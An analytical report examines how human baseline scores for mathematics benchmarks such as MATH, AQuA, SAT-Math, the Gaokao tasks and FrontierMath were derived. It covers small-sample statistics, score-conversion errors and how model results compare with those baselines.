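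MATH-500 scores are now so high that a new result barely helps show which model is better. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* reports scores between 98.2% and 99.2% for the top models. That 1.0-point range is smaller than its estimate of the uncertainty in a difference between two models, about 3.4 points. Vals AI has stopped running its test on new models for this reason.

Developers of the leading models have also largely dropped MATH. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* lists GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam among the harder tests that they now report. Stanford HAI's survey still plots MATH in its overview chart, but its 2026 section on mathematics covers FrontierMath, MathArena and theorem proving. In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had set a new mathematics record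 of 170 on an index that combines several benchmarks. That score can't be converted into a percentage on MATH.

New MATH-500 scores still appear, but mostly for much weaker models. *Think Twice*, a technical report from October 2026, compares small base models that score between 14.4% and 53.2%. MATH-500 can still distinguish between models at this level, while the 2026 AIME is too hard to do so, since each of them scored either 0% or 3.3% on it. Their MATH-500 scores are lower than the best from 2023 and don't represent the best of 2026.

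Far fewer scores are available for the rest of AGIEval's mathematics. *Think Twice* and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* both report AGIEval as a single average over its English tasks, which cover law, logic and reading as well as mathematics, so Nemotron's 78.7% can't be compared with the human figure for AQuA or SAT-Math. The average also excludes the Gaokao questions, which are in Chinese. The latest frontier scores found for AQuA, SAT-Math and both Gaokao tasks are GPT-4's from 2023.

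Models have therefore clearly passed both human figures on MATH. On SAT-Math, GPT-4 had already comfortably passed the human average and roughly matched the top figure. Current models very probably exceed the human average of 85 on AQuA too, because most of its problems are easier than the ones they now solve almost without error, though mistakes in the answer key could lower their scores. They probably exceed the Gaokao average as well, but the evidence is weaker there, since the last score on the fill-in questions was 16.1%.

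| Test | Human "average" | Human "top" | GPT-4's best score, 2023 | Latest frontier score found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 40 | 90 | 47.7 (AGIEval's 1,000 problems) | 94.8 (o1, September 2024) |
| MATH-500 | 40 | 90 | 78.2 (GPT-4-based system, 1,860 attempts and a verifier) | 99.4 (GPT-5, a 2025 model, tested by Artificial Analysis) |
| MATH, Vals AI's 500 problems | 40 | 90 | none found | 96.4 (Gemini 3 Pro, list of January 2026) |
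| AQuA | 85 | 100 | 74.0 | none found after 2023 |
| SAT-Math | 66 | 94 | 95.0 | none found after 2023 |
| Gaokao, multiple choice | 73 | 96 | 50.7 | none found after 2023 |
| Gaokao, fill in the blank | 73 | 96 | 16.1 | none found after 2023 |

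## How the human score on MATH was obtained

Both human figures for MATH come from six university computer science students. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues drew 20 problems at random from the test set and gave each student an hour to solve them without a calculator. Four of the students had co-written the paper that introduced MATH, and the other two were friends or acquaintances of its authors.

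| Participant | Correct out of 20 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't like mathematics | 8 | 40% |
| Ambivalent towards mathematics | 13 | 65% |
| Likes mathematics | 14 | 70% |
| Likes mathematics | 15 | 75% |
| Perfect score on the AMC 10, several times at the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) | 18 | 90% |
| Three gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) | 18 | 90% |

The medallist missed two problems because of small arithmetic errors. Hendrycks and colleagues called the comparison "rough but informative" and added that an expert with enough time would in theory score 100%. They said they couldn't use crowdworkers because the problems require a lot of time and a strong mathematical background.

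They also printed the 20 problems, which vary enormously in difficulty. One just asks which number other than 15 has the square 225. Another asks for the smallest possible value, for $x$ between −1 and 1, of

$$\sqrt{58 - 42x} + \sqrt{149 - 140\sqrt{1 - x^2}}.$$

This problem has a short geometric solution, although it looks like a calculus problem. Put $x = \cos\theta$ and let $P = (7\cos\theta, 7\sin\theta)$ be a point on a circle of radius 7. The first root is the distance from $P$ to $(3, 0)$, and the second is the distance from $P$ to $(0, 10)$. The sum is smallest when $P$ lies on the segment between these two points, so the answer is $\sqrt{3^2 + 10^2} = \sqrt{109}$. An hour for 20 problems allows three minutes each, and few people would find this solution in that time.

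### What "40 to 90" leaves out

The MATH paper's introduction mentions only two of the six human scores, the lowest and the medallist's, and others copied this shorthand from it. *Mind meets machine* (2023), a study of GPT-4, repeats the same two scores, and AGIEval reused them as its "average" and "top" human scores.

The six students tested by Hendrycks and colleagues together got 86 of 120 answers right, a mean of 71.7%. The median was 72.5%, halfway between 14 and 15 out of 20. The 40% figure was the lowest of the six scores, not an average, and belonged to a doctoral student in computer science. GPT-4's 47.7% in 2023 was almost 8 points above that 40% baseline but 24 points below the students' mean.

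One student's result is hardly evidence that people in general would score 40%. That figure may well be right as a guess, since most adults have less mathematical training than a doctoral student in computer science, but the true figure for adults could be lower still.

### How much a score out of 20 can show

Each student's score only estimates how they would do on all 5,000 test problems. The usual margin of error, 1.96 standard errors either way, gives the medallist a range of 77% to 103%, although no score can exceed 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that this formula is generally unreliable for small tests and usually makes the range too narrow.

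The exact Clopper–Pearson method avoids this problem. For a score of 18 out of 20, its lower limit is the accuracy at which a person would have a 2.5% chance of getting 18 or more right, and its upper limit is the accuracy at which the chance of getting 18 or fewer is 2.5%. The resulting 95% interval runs from about 68% to 99%. For 8 out of 20, it runs from about 19% to 64%. Bowyer and colleagues consider these intervals wider than necessary and recommend the Wilson interval, which gives 70% to 97% and 22% to 61%, but the difference is too small to matter here.

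Now suppose that a model scores 97% on MATH. It is clearly more accurate than the weakest participant, whose interval ends at 64%. To compare it with the medallist, imagine a person whose true accuracy is also 97%. That person gets all 20 right with probability $0.97^{20}$ and exactly 19 right with probability $20 \times 0.03 \times 0.97^{19}$, so

$$P(\text{18 or fewer}) = 1 - 0.97^{20} - 20 \times 0.03 \times 0.97^{19} \approx 1 - 0.544 - 0.336 = 0.12.$$

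A person as accurate as the model would score no higher than the medallist did about one time in eight, so the medallist's score doesn't show that the model is better.

GPT-4's score of 47.7% was well inside the weakest participant's interval, so it didn't show that GPT-4 had passed even that person. OpenAI's o1 passed 90% in 2024 with a score of 94.8%, but a person with a true accuracy of 94.8% would get 18 or fewer of 20 problems right about 28% of the time.

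GPT-5 scored 99.4% on MATH-500, and a person that accurate would get 18 or fewer of the medallist's 20 problems right only about 0.6% of the time. GPT-5's score is also an estimate, from 500 problems, so a fairer calculation pools the two results, which contain five errors in 520 answers. If GPT-5 and the medallist were equally accurate, at least two of those five errors would fall among the medallist's 20 answers only about 1.3% of the time. So GPT-5 is very probably more accurate than the medallist was with an hour and no calculator. However, the medallist's only mistakes were in arithmetic, and a second hour for checking might have removed them.

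### Six people, one set of problems

All six students worked on the same 20 problems. If the draw happened to be easy, all their scores were too high together, and testing more people on those problems wouldn't have helped. With $P$ people and $Q$ problems, the variance of the average score is

$$\frac{\sigma_p^2}{P} + \frac{\sigma_q^2}{Q} + \frac{\sigma_{pq}^2}{PQ},$$

where $\sigma_p$ is how much people differ in ability, $\sigma_q$ is how much problems differ in difficulty, and $\sigma_{pq}$ covers everything else, such as one person's luck with one problem. More people make the first and last terms smaller but leave the middle term as it was.

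The spread of the six scores gives a rough estimate of the first and last terms combined. The scores have a standard deviation of 18.6 points, so the standard error of their mean is $18.6/\sqrt{6} \approx 7.6$ points.

The middle term depends on how much problems differ in difficulty. Six students are too few to estimate this, but results from the contests can be used instead. The Mathematical Association of America (MAA), which runs the AMC and the AIME, has published the share of contestants who answered each question correctly. In MAA's *Analysis of the 2011 AMC 10 A Results*, this share ranges from 3% to 87% over the 25 questions, with a standard deviation of about 26 points. If MATH problems vary about as much, a sample of 20 problems adds a standard error of roughly 5.7 points. The two errors combine to about 9.5 points, so the 71.7% could easily be off by more than 10 points in either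 direction.

With 600 students instead of six, the first error would fall below 1 point and the second would still be 5.7. Giving each of the six students a different set of 20 problems would have cut the second error to about 2.3 points without giving any student more problems to solve. *Can Language Models Rival Mathematics Students?* (2024) used a similar design for combinatorics, splitting 35 Ukrainian participants aged 13 to 18 into five groups and giving each group a different pack of 25 problems, 125 in all.

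Researchers who test models already account for how the choice of questions affects a score. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger imaginary set, and recommends reporting a standard error with every score. Psychologists' results can likewise depend on which words or pictures they show to volunteers. *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons?* warns that if an analysis treats only the participants as a sample, its conclusions may hold only for the items used.

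### Whom the six students represent

These error calculations treat the six students as a random sample of some population, but it's hard to say which one. They aren't a random sample of computer science students, because two of the six were olympiad contestants. Art of Problem Solving, a company that prepares pupils for mathematics contests, puts the cut-off for the AIME at about the top 6% of AMC 12 entrants. In MAA's *2026 USAMO and USAJMO Invitations Determined* (2026), about the top 11% of AIME participants went on to that year's national olympiads, one of which is for younger pupils. A USAMO qualifier is therefore around the top 1% of contest entrants, who are mostly keen on mathematics to begin with, and a three-time IMO gold medallist is far rarer.

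The people tested on MATH were also not a sample of mathematicians, though mathematicians might not have done better. In *Soohak* (2026), a benchmark of olympiad, graduate-course and research problems, five teams of people attempted 79 of the problems. The best team, made up of mathematics students with olympiad experience, beat a team of researchers with doctorates in mathematics and computer science. Recent contest practice probably matters even more on MATH, which consists entirely of contest problems.

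Four of the six people tested were authors who had helped make the benchmark. Some may have already seen problems from it, which would have raised their scores. The paper doesn't identify the authors' scores, so readers can't exclude them and recalculate.

The study is probably best read as six separate cases. It shows that a very strong solver can get about 90% in an hour by hand, and that a doctoral student in a technical subject can get 40%. Hendrycks and colleagues never claimed much more than that.

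In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) ask benchmark makers for both qualities. The MATH study does much better on transparency than on rigor. It reports the instructions, the time limit, the ban on calculators and how the participants knew the authors.

### Later measurements and contest results

The only later human measurement found for MATH is even smaller, with one participant. It comes from *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), by METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do. To find out how long the problems take people, the researcher Thomas Kwa attempted problems from the training set, without a calculator or other tools, until there were four from each of the five difficulty levels. The result was 24 of 28 right, or 86%. Kwa had taken the AIME four times at school and competed three times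 in the national olympiads.

The exact interval for 24 out of 28 is about 67% to 96%, but this is only a rough guide because Kwa's mix of levels may have differed from the test set's. The score is close to the two scores of 18 out of 20, and it comes from a person with a similar background who worked on a different set of problems. This makes 90% a bit more believable as a figure for former olympiad contestants, though it isn't evidence about anyone else.

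Contest results cover vastly more people. In 2011, the four AMC 10 and AMC 12 papers had 210,153 official entries between them. The published averages need converting before anyone can compare them with a model's accuracy, though. In MAA's *American Mathematics Competitions 2011 AMC 10 A Results*, the average score is 67.7 out of 150, which looks like 45%. But a correct answer earns 6 points, a wrong one nothing and a blank 1.5. The average student got 8.89 of the 25 questions right and left 9.59 blank, and

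$$6 \times 8.89 + 1.5 \times 9.59 \approx 67.7.$$

The share of correct answers was therefore 35.5%. On the other three papers it was between 33% and 41%. The 153,211 younger pupils in the MAA's table for the 2010 AMC 8 averaged 40%.

These percentages are close to the 40% in AGIEval, but they don't confirm it, because the tests are different. MATH includes many easier problems, on which the same pupils would do better. The AMC papers offer five options per question, which helps people who can't solve it. On question 21 of the 2011 AMC 10 A, 64% of contestants left it blank and the rest were spread almost evenly over the five options, with 7% choosing the correct one. Most of that 7% were probably guessing, and would have scored nothing on the same question in MATH, which doesn't offer options.

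Looking up the contest result for each MATH problem and averaging those would be better, but this works for only a small part of the benchmark. Yue, Madaan and colleagues (2024), in *HARP*, collected 5,409 problems from the AMC, the AIME and related American contests, and found that only 790 overlapped with MATH's 12,500. They think MATH came from an older version of Alcumus, the practice section of Art of Problem Solving's website, which would explain why many of its problems have no matching contest question. Most of the overlapping problems at level 5 in MATH, its hardest level, are only at level 3 or 4 out of 6 in *HARP*.

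Ding, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Easy2Hard-Bench*, went a step further and turned the published results for AMC, AIME and HMMT (another American contest) questions into a single scale of difficulty. They used item response theory, the statistical method behind many school tests. In its simplest form, a person of ability $\theta$ solves a problem of difficulty $b$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}.$$

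Someone whose ability equals a problem's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it, and someone 2 units above it has about an 88% chance. If researchers placed all the MATH problems on such a scale, they could estimate what an average AMC entrant, or one in the top 1%, would score on the whole benchmark. But they would first have to estimate the difficulty of thousands of problems that have no contest results.

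For now, the AIME probably offers the best large comparison. Its answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so guessing hardly helps, and only the final answer counts, as on MATH. Contestants get three hours for 15 questions, four times as long per question as the six students had. The 6,528 students in MAA's *2010 Composite AIME / AMC Matrix for All Participants* had already qualified through the AMC, and they averaged 4.92 out of 15, or 33%. On one of that year's two papers, MAA counted 40 students out of 3,618 with 13 or more correct answers.

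By 2025, models outperformed nearly all such pupils. The best models scored above 95% on all but the last two questions of that year's AIME papers, and Epoch AI puts GPT-5 at 69% on those two. A model with those accuracies would average about 13.7 out of 15. The papers were 15 years apart and may not be equally hard, but a difference in difficulty is unlikely to explain the gap between 4.9 and 13.7.

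The AIME comparison is less informative about the easy problems in MATH, where strong contestants and models both score close to 100% and differ only in how often they slip. METR estimated that a contestant who gets about 10 out of 15 on the AIME, roughly among the best 250 in the United States, has a 98% chance of answering the first question correctly. Measuring such small error rates would take hundreds of problems per person, but the six students each had 20.

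## How the human scores on AQuA and AGIEval were estimated

The human scores on MATH come from six people who attempted its problems. Those on AQuA come from people who never saw its questions. *Program Induction by Rationale Generation* reports no human test. The figures of 85 and 100 come from AGIEval, where Zhong and colleagues estimated them from exam results. They took the exam score of an average test-taker and of one in the top 1%, and turned each into a percentage of the full score:

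$$\text{human figure} = 100 \times \frac{\text{exam score}}{\text{full score}}.$$

They describe the same method for the SAT and the Gaokao.

AGIEval lists AQuA's questions under the GMAT and the GRE, but no GMAT or GRE candidate took them as a test, and crowdworkers wrote about two-thirds of the collection. If the test set has the same mix, crowdworkers wrote about 170 of its 254 questions. Exam boards normally try out new questions on real candidates before counting them toward scores. Ling and colleagues checked a sample of each crowdworker's questions by hand, which catches bad work but doesn't measure how hard the questions are.

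So the 85 is a fair estimate for AQuA only if a percentage of the full score is close to the percentage of questions answered correctly, which there is good reason to doubt, and if AQuA's questions are about as hard as the exams', which nobody has checked.

### Why a scaled score is not a percentage correct

Exams like the SAT report scaled scores. The examiners count a candidate's correct answers and convert the count to a fixed scale, adjusting for slight differences in difficulty between versions of the exam. The scale needn't start at zero, and an extra correct answer can add more points in one part of the scale than in another.

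AGIEval's SAT figures of 66 and 94 closely match SAT totals divided by the maximum score. The SAT total runs from 400 to 1600. A total of 1050, about the average in the early 2020s, is 65.6% of 1600, and a total of 1500, which only the top 1 or 2% of candidates reach, is 93.8%.

The problem is easiest to see at the bottom of the scale. A candidate who gets everything wrong still receives 400, which this method counts as 25%. Measuring from the bottom of the scale instead gives

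$$\frac{1050 - 400}{1600 - 400} \approx 54\% \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{1500 - 400}{1600 - 400} \approx 92\%.$$

These figures aren't percentages of correct answers either, but they show how much the human scores depend on an arbitrary choice of method. Switching from AGIEval's method to the other barely changes the top figure but lowers the average by more than 11 points. GPT-4 scored 95.0% on SAT-Math, higher than all four figures. When it answered without writing out any steps, it scored 64.6%, which is just below the average under AGIEval's method and ten points above the average under the other.

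### An earlier estimate, for word analogies

Researchers had estimated human accuracy from exam averages long before AGIEval, and at least one of them converted the averages better. Turney (2004), in *Human-Level Performance on Word Analogy Questions by Latent Relational Analysis*, reported that a program had reached human level on word analogies from the SAT. In a typical question, the solver must recognize that mason is to stone as carpenter is to wood, not as teacher is to chalk. The program answered 56% of 374 such questions correctly, and Turney estimated that the average student scored 57%.

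No students had sat this set of 374 questions. The 57% comes from a calculation that Turney had made with Michael Littman in 2003. Turney and Littman (2005), in *Corpus-based Learning of Analogies and Semantic Relations*, set it out as follows. In 2002 the SAT's verbal part had 78 questions with five options each. A correct answer earned one point and a wrong one cost a quarter of a point, so that blind guessing earned nothing on average. The average scaled score that year was 504 on a scale from 200 to 800, and tables from the College Board, which runs the SAT, showed that this corresponded to 36 points. For a student who answers every question and gets $c$ of them right,

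$$c - \frac{78 - c}{4} = 36,$$

so $c = 44.4$, which is 57% of 78. Dividing 504 by 800, as AGIEval's method would, gives 63%.

| Questions answered correctly | Scaled score (200 to 800) | Scaled score as a share of 800 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (blind guessing) | 225 | 28.1% |
| 41% | 410 | 51.3% |
| 57% (average student) | 504 | 63.0% |
| 71% | 580 | 72.5% |
| 82% | 645 | 80.6% |
| 92% | 740 | 92.5% |

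Dividing the scaled score by 800 gives a fairly accurate percentage correct for good students, but increasingly overestimates it for weaker ones. In a longer version of this table, in the 2003 report *Learning Analogies and Semantic Relations*, 61% correct corresponds to a scaled score of about 525, which is 66% of 800. If scaled scores on the SAT mathematics test were related to percentages correct in the same way as on that verbal test, AGIEval's average would be about five percentage points too high. This is only a rough estimate of the error, because the subject is different and the SAT has changed a good deal since 2002.

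The longer table also shows that students could make a few mistakes and still get a very high scaled score, since 97% correct earned between 780 and 800. AGIEval's "top" figure of 100 on AQuA therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the best candidates get every question right, even on their own exam.

Turney's method still requires the questions to be as hard as the exam they stand in for. Turney and Littman assumed that analogies were as hard as the rest of the verbal test, but warned that they might be somewhat harder, which would make 57% too high. In *Similarity of Semantic Relations*, Turney later split the 374 questions by origin. The program correctly answered 61.1% of the 190 from a book of real SAT exams and 51.1% of the other 184, which came mostly from guidebooks and preparation websites. Questions written to resemble an exam, which make up most of AQuA, can evidently be quite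 a bit harder than the exam itself, and could just as well be easier.

The standard for "human level" was also rather lenient. Turney counted a program as human-level whenever 57% fell within the 95% confidence interval around its score. One program's interval on the full set ran from 51.2% to 61.5%. A shorter test has a wider interval, so a lower score can qualify. On one subset of 100 questions, the same program scored 51% and still counted as human-level, because the interval reached 61.1%.

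By the same rule, GPT-4's 74.0% on AQuA's 254 questions would count as human-level if the average person scored between about 69% and 79%. The human score was estimated at 85%, so GPT-4 fell short in 2023, but it would have counted as human-level if that estimate was about six points too high.

### Trying to reconstruct the 85

Zhong and colleagues don't give the GMAT and GRE scores behind their AQuA figures. They describe their average both as the average of all test-takers and as the 50% mark, so it isn't clear whether they used means or medians.

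Neither exam's average works out to 85 by itself. In the years before AGIEval, the average score on the GRE's quantitative section, which runs from 130 to 170, was roughly 154, or 91% of the full score. The average GMAT total, which then ran from 200 to 800, was roughly 570, or 71%.

Some combinations do give AGIEval's average of 85. One weights the two percentages by the number of candidates a year, which AGIEval lists as 340,000 for the GRE and 150,000 for the GMAT. But the same method gives 98 or 99 for the top 1%, where AGIEval has 100, because a GMAT total at that level is around 760. Another possibility is to use only the quantitative sections and count them equally. The average GMAT quantitative score was roughly 40, and the highest in practice was 51. This gives about 85 for the average and 100 for the top.

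The last calculation fits both figures, but this is weak evidence that Zhong and colleagues used it. Two exams offer a choice of sections, maximum scores and weights, so trying enough combinations will probably produce 85, and the figure can't be reconstructed with confidence.

If the 85 was calculated this way, it is probably much too high as a percentage of correct answers. The lowest possible GRE quantitative score, 130, would count as 76%. An average candidate, with 154, is only 60% of the way up the scale. That 60% isn't a share of correct answers either, because the GRE and the GMAT give harder questions later to people who do well early on. Two candidates can therefore answer the same share of their questions correctly and get very different scores.

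This makes the 2023 comparison on AQuA hard to interpret. GPT-4 was well below average candidates if they would get 85% of the questions right, but already level with them or ahead if they would get 60 or 70%.

### One pair of figures for several tasks

AGIEval uses the same human scores, 66 and 94, for SAT mathematics and SAT English because both scores come from the SAT total. It also uses them for a version of the English task without the reading passages. The people who took the SAT had the passages, so comparing their scores with those of a model that doesn't have them is fairly meaningless.

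AGIEval also gives a single pair of human scores, 56 and 91, for the three sections of the law school admission test (LSAT), though the sections test different things. Dividing by the full score can't have produced the average of 56, because LSAT scores run from 120 to 180 and even the lowest possible score is 67% of the full score. Zhong and colleagues must have converted the LSAT in some other way, perhaps from counts of correct answers, but they don't explain how. This is another reason not to assume that the AQuA figures came from a simple division.

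The Gaokao figures of 73 and 96 apply to both the multiple-choice and the fill-in-the-blank mathematics questions. People usually do better when they have options to choose from, so an average of 73 is unlikely to be right for both.

The 73% human average that AGIEval gives for Gaokao mathematics also covers the whole exam, including written solutions that AGIEval left out. Those solutions, which an examiner has to mark, were worth 70 of the 150 marks in the usual national papers of that period. An average of 73% is 109.5 marks. A student with that total could have earned all 70 marks for the written solutions and 39.5 of the other 80, or 29.5 for the written solutions and all 80 of the others. The average on the questions that AGIEval kept could therefore be anywhere from 49% to 100%. It is probably above 73%, since the written questions include some of the hardest on the paper.

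GPT-4 was below average even on the most favourable assumption. Multiple-choice questions carried 60 of those 80 marks and blanks the other 20. With these weights, GPT-4's 50.7% and 16.1% combine to

$$0.75 \times 50.7 + 0.25 \times 16.1 \approx 42\%,$$

which is less than 49%. This conclusion does assume that 73% is the right average for the whole exam, and Zhong and colleagues give no source for it.

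The "average human" also differs between tasks. On SAT-Math it is mostly an American pupil applying to college, on the Gaokao tasks a Chinese school-leaver, and on AQuA an applicant to business or graduate school. The gap between the human scores of 85 on AQuA and 66 on SAT-Math therefore doesn't show that AQuA is easier.

### Did GPT-4 beat the average person in mathematics competitions?

The best-known claim based on these figures is that GPT-4 exceeded average human performance in mathematics competitions. Zhong and colleagues made it in the abstract of their 2023 paper and repeated it in the abstract and conclusion of the 2024 conference version.

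The claim compares GPT-4's 47.7% on MATH with a human "average" of 40%, but that 40% is the lowest of the six scores that Hendrycks and colleagues reported. The mean of the six is 71.7%, above GPT-4's score. A reader could easily mistake the 40% for the average of a large group, because the caption of AGIEval's main chart describes its averages as covering all test-takers, and the table of exams lists 300,000 participants for the AMC and 3,000 for the AIME beside MATH.

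Even the comparison with that one student depends on the prompt, because GPT-4 passed 40% with only one of the four kinds of prompt. This makes the result a poor basis for a statement about people in general. Zhong and colleagues used that kind of prompt for every exam in their chart, though, so they hadn't picked it to make GPT-4 look good on MATH. It is also reasonable to give a model its best prompt to measure what it can do.

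The claim could still be true of some group. Most adults would probably score below 47.7% on MATH, but people who enter mathematics competitions might well score higher. Nobody has given the MATH problems to a sample of contestants, so the claim about competitions is unsupported, though it hasn't been shown to be false.

The similar claim about the SAT is much safer. GPT-4's 95.0% on SAT-Math is 29 points above AGIEval's human average, and converting scaled scores is unlikely to have introduced an error nearly that large.

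### Sixteen students who did answer AQuA questions

Only one published human test on AQuA questions was found, a small one from the University of Warsaw. In *Measuring and Improving BERT's Mathematical Abilities by Predicting the Order of Reasoning*, Piekos, Michalewski and Malinowski (2021) trained versions of BERT, a small language model from Google, on AQuA. The best version answered 37.0% of the test questions correctly. They then wanted to know whether questions that were hard for the model were also hard for people.

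To measure difficulty for the model, they looked at where it ranked the correct answer among the five options. A question on which the correct option came first was in the easiest group, and one on which it came last was in the hardest. One of their examples from the hardest group asks in how many ways a boy can climb ten steps if he takes one or two at a time. His last move covers either one step or two, so the number of ways for $n$ steps is

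$$w_n = w_{n-1} + w_{n-2}.$$

Starting from $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 2$, this gives 3, 5, 8 and so on up to $w_{10} = 89$. A person who spots the pattern can work this out in a minute or so. BERT's answer, 91, was wrong.

Piekos and colleagues compared plain BERT with a version also trained to detect when two steps of a written solution were in the wrong order. They classed questions as easy, medium or hard for each model and took two questions from each of the nine combinations. Sixteen volunteers, all students of mathematics or informatics, worked on these 18 questions and rated the difficulty of each from 1 to 10.

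The students solved all the questions correctly. They tended to give higher difficulty ratings to questions that were harder for the models, and their ratings matched the difficulty for the BERT version trained on the order of steps more closely than the difficulty for plain BERT. Piekos and colleagues suggest that the trained version could solve the most straightforward questions, whereas plain BERT relied on shortcuts such as picking the roundest number.

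The result is weak evidence for a human baseline of 100%, the figure that would match AGIEval's "top" score. The study's purpose was to compare difficulty, and its design is poorly suited to measuring accuracy. The 18 questions were not a random sample of AQuA, and the paper doesn't mention a time limit. Even for a random sample, 18 correct answers out of 18 would be compatible with a true accuracy as low as 81%, by the exact method applied earlier to the MATH scores. The students had also chosen to study mathematics or informatics at university. The study makes it believable that such people get nearly all of AQuA right, but it gives hardly any information about the average GMAT or GRE candidate.

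### What exam averages are good for

Zhong and colleagues reasonably argue for using exams such as the Gaokao and the SAT because they set officially recognised standards for human ability. By their count, 12 million people take the Gaokao each year and 1.7 million take the SAT, far more than a benchmark maker could recruit for a comparable trial. Candidates also have a strong reason to do their best, unlike poorly paid crowdworkers, and the results are free for researchers to use.

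Sampling error is negligible with this many test takers. The average SAT total of 1.7 million people has a standard error of well under one point on the 1600-point scale, whereas the mean of the six students on MATH could easily be off by ten percentage points. The main errors in AGIEval's figures come from the conversion to percentages and from the mismatch between the exam's questions and the benchmark's, and a larger sample would not remove them.

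A better way to use the exams is to convert the model's result to an exam score, rather than converting people's results. Researchers can give a model a complete official paper, count its correct answers, and look up the scaled score and percentile in the table used for human candidates. Turney and Littman did something similar when they placed their program's 47% on the analogy questions at about the 29th percentile of students. To allow this, AGIEval would need to keep whole SAT papers together with their conversion tables. The method is impossible for AQuA because most of its questions never belonged to an exam, so a usable human average would require having people answer them.

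## Whether people and models are tested under like conditions

A researcher who recruited people to answer AQuA's questions would still have to decide how much time to give them, whether to allow calculators, and which of a model's possible scores to compare with theirs. Any of these choices can change a score by more than the difference between people and models.

On MATH, the conditions for people and models differed on most of these points. The six students had an hour for 20 problems and no calculator. Minerva's 50.3% came from a vote over 64 attempts at each problem, and OpenAI generally ran o1 at its maximum computation setting.

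### Measuring the gap

The simplest way to compare a model with people is the difference $a - h$, where $a$ is the share of questions the model answers correctly and $h$ is the share people answer correctly. GPT-4's best score on AQuA was 74.0% and AGIEval's human average is 85%, so the difference is −11 percentage points.

The AI Index uses a ratio instead, which Stanford HAI calculates for the best model of each year:

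$$R = 100 \times \frac{a}{h}.$$

A value of 105% means that the model's score was 5% higher than the baseline in relative terms, so if the baseline was 40%, the model scored 42%. By this measure, GPT-4 reached 87% of the human average on AQuA.

The ratio of model to human accuracy on MATH cannot exceed 111% when the human baseline is 90%, so a line that flattens just above 100% may only mean that there were no more questions to get right. The ratio can also make a large difference in mistakes look small. GPT-5's 99.4% on MATH-500 is 110% of the medallist's 90%, but a person who scores 90% makes about 17 times as many mistakes.

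Neither measure allows for guessing. A program that picks AQuA options at random scores 20%, which is already 24% of the human average. Suppose that a test-taker knows the answers to a share $k$ of the questions and guesses blindly among five options on the rest. Then

$$a = k + \frac{1-k}{5}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k = \frac{a - 0.2}{0.8}.$$

Correcting for guessing on five-option questions lowers GPT-4's score from 74.0% to 67.5% and the human average from 85% to about 81%, so the gap grows from 11 points to nearly 14. The correction matters more for weak models. ChatGPT, which scored 31.9% before the correction, falls from 38% of the human average to 18%.

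This correction never changes who is ahead if both sides answered the same kind of question, because it applies the same rule to both scores. It is most useful when the formats differ. *HumanVQA*, the 2026 study of questions about images, allows a rough check. People who read the question first and looked at the image for as long as they liked scored 73.6% with two options, and 57.8% on the same items with the original options, where chance was about 25%. Corrected for the chance level in each format, these scores become 47% and 44%, so guessing accounts for most of the difference. The formula's assumption about guessing is still crude, because someone who can rule out two of five options guesses right more than one time in five, and a tempting wrong option can push scores below chance.

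A percentile doesn't need a human average at all. It is the share of contestants whom the model beats:

$$\text{percentile} = 100 \times \frac{\text{contestants with a lower score}}{\text{all contestants}}.$$

In 2026, systems from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu got full marks on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems. InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026) reports that only seven of the 666 human contestants did the same, so the systems beat 99% of them. In 2025, systems from Google and OpenAI scored 35 out of 42, exactly the gold threshold. Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition* reports that about 10% of contestants reached gold level, which puts those systems ahead of roughly 90%.

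Percentiles depend on the year's problems as well as on who enters. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the IMO usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems, but in 2025 it had only one hard problem, which was exceptionally hard. The systems solved the other five. If there had been a second hard problem, they might have missed gold or stood out more clearly from the contestants, and we can't tell which from the results.

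### Forty people against o4-mini

Epoch AI's FrontierMath contest at MIT is one of the better-documented human trials in mathematics, but the result depends on how one combines the teams' results. Eight teams of four or five people each had four and a half hours. They could search the web and write code, but they couldn't use generative AI or ask anyone outside the team. Seven of the 23 questions were "general" ones that a strong undergraduate could attempt, and the other sixteen were "advanced" questions in topology, algebraic geometry, combinatorics and number theory, which Epoch AI had picked to suit the experts taking part.

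Prize money gave people good reason to try. The top three teams won $1,000, $800 and $400, and the other participants received $150. Advanced questions earned two points instead of one, and a team got an extra point for each of the five areas in which it solved at least one question. The published percentages count every question equally instead of using these points.

The teams generally solved three to six questions, averaging 19%. OpenAI's o4-mini solved five, or 22%. Between them, the teams solved eight different questions (35%), including all five that o4-mini solved.

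Epoch AI thinks the average is a little too low as a human baseline, because no team had an expert in every advanced subject. The 35% is too high because it amounts to a pass@8 score, which counts a problem as solved if any of eight attempts succeeds. Epoch AI therefore puts human performance in the contest between 20% and 30%.

A further adjustment is needed to say anything about FrontierMath as a whole. Research-level questions made up 70% of the contest but only 40% of the full benchmark at the time. Epoch AI calculated a separate score for each of three difficulty tiers and weighted them by their share of the benchmark:

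$$S = 0.2\,s_1 + 0.4\,s_2 + 0.4\,s_3.$$

This raised the average team's score to about 30%, the combined score to 52%, and o4-mini's score to about 37%. The model had scored only 19% when Epoch AI tested it on the full benchmark. The same model can therefore score well above or well below people.

| Human figure | Human score | o4-mini | Difference in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average team | 19% | 22% | +3 | 114% |
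| Best team | 26% | 22% | −4 | 83% |
| At least one of eight teams | 35% | 22% | −13 | 63% |
| Average team, reweighted | 30% | 37%, reweighted | +7 | 123% |
| Average team, reweighted | 30% | 19%, full benchmark | −11 | 63% |

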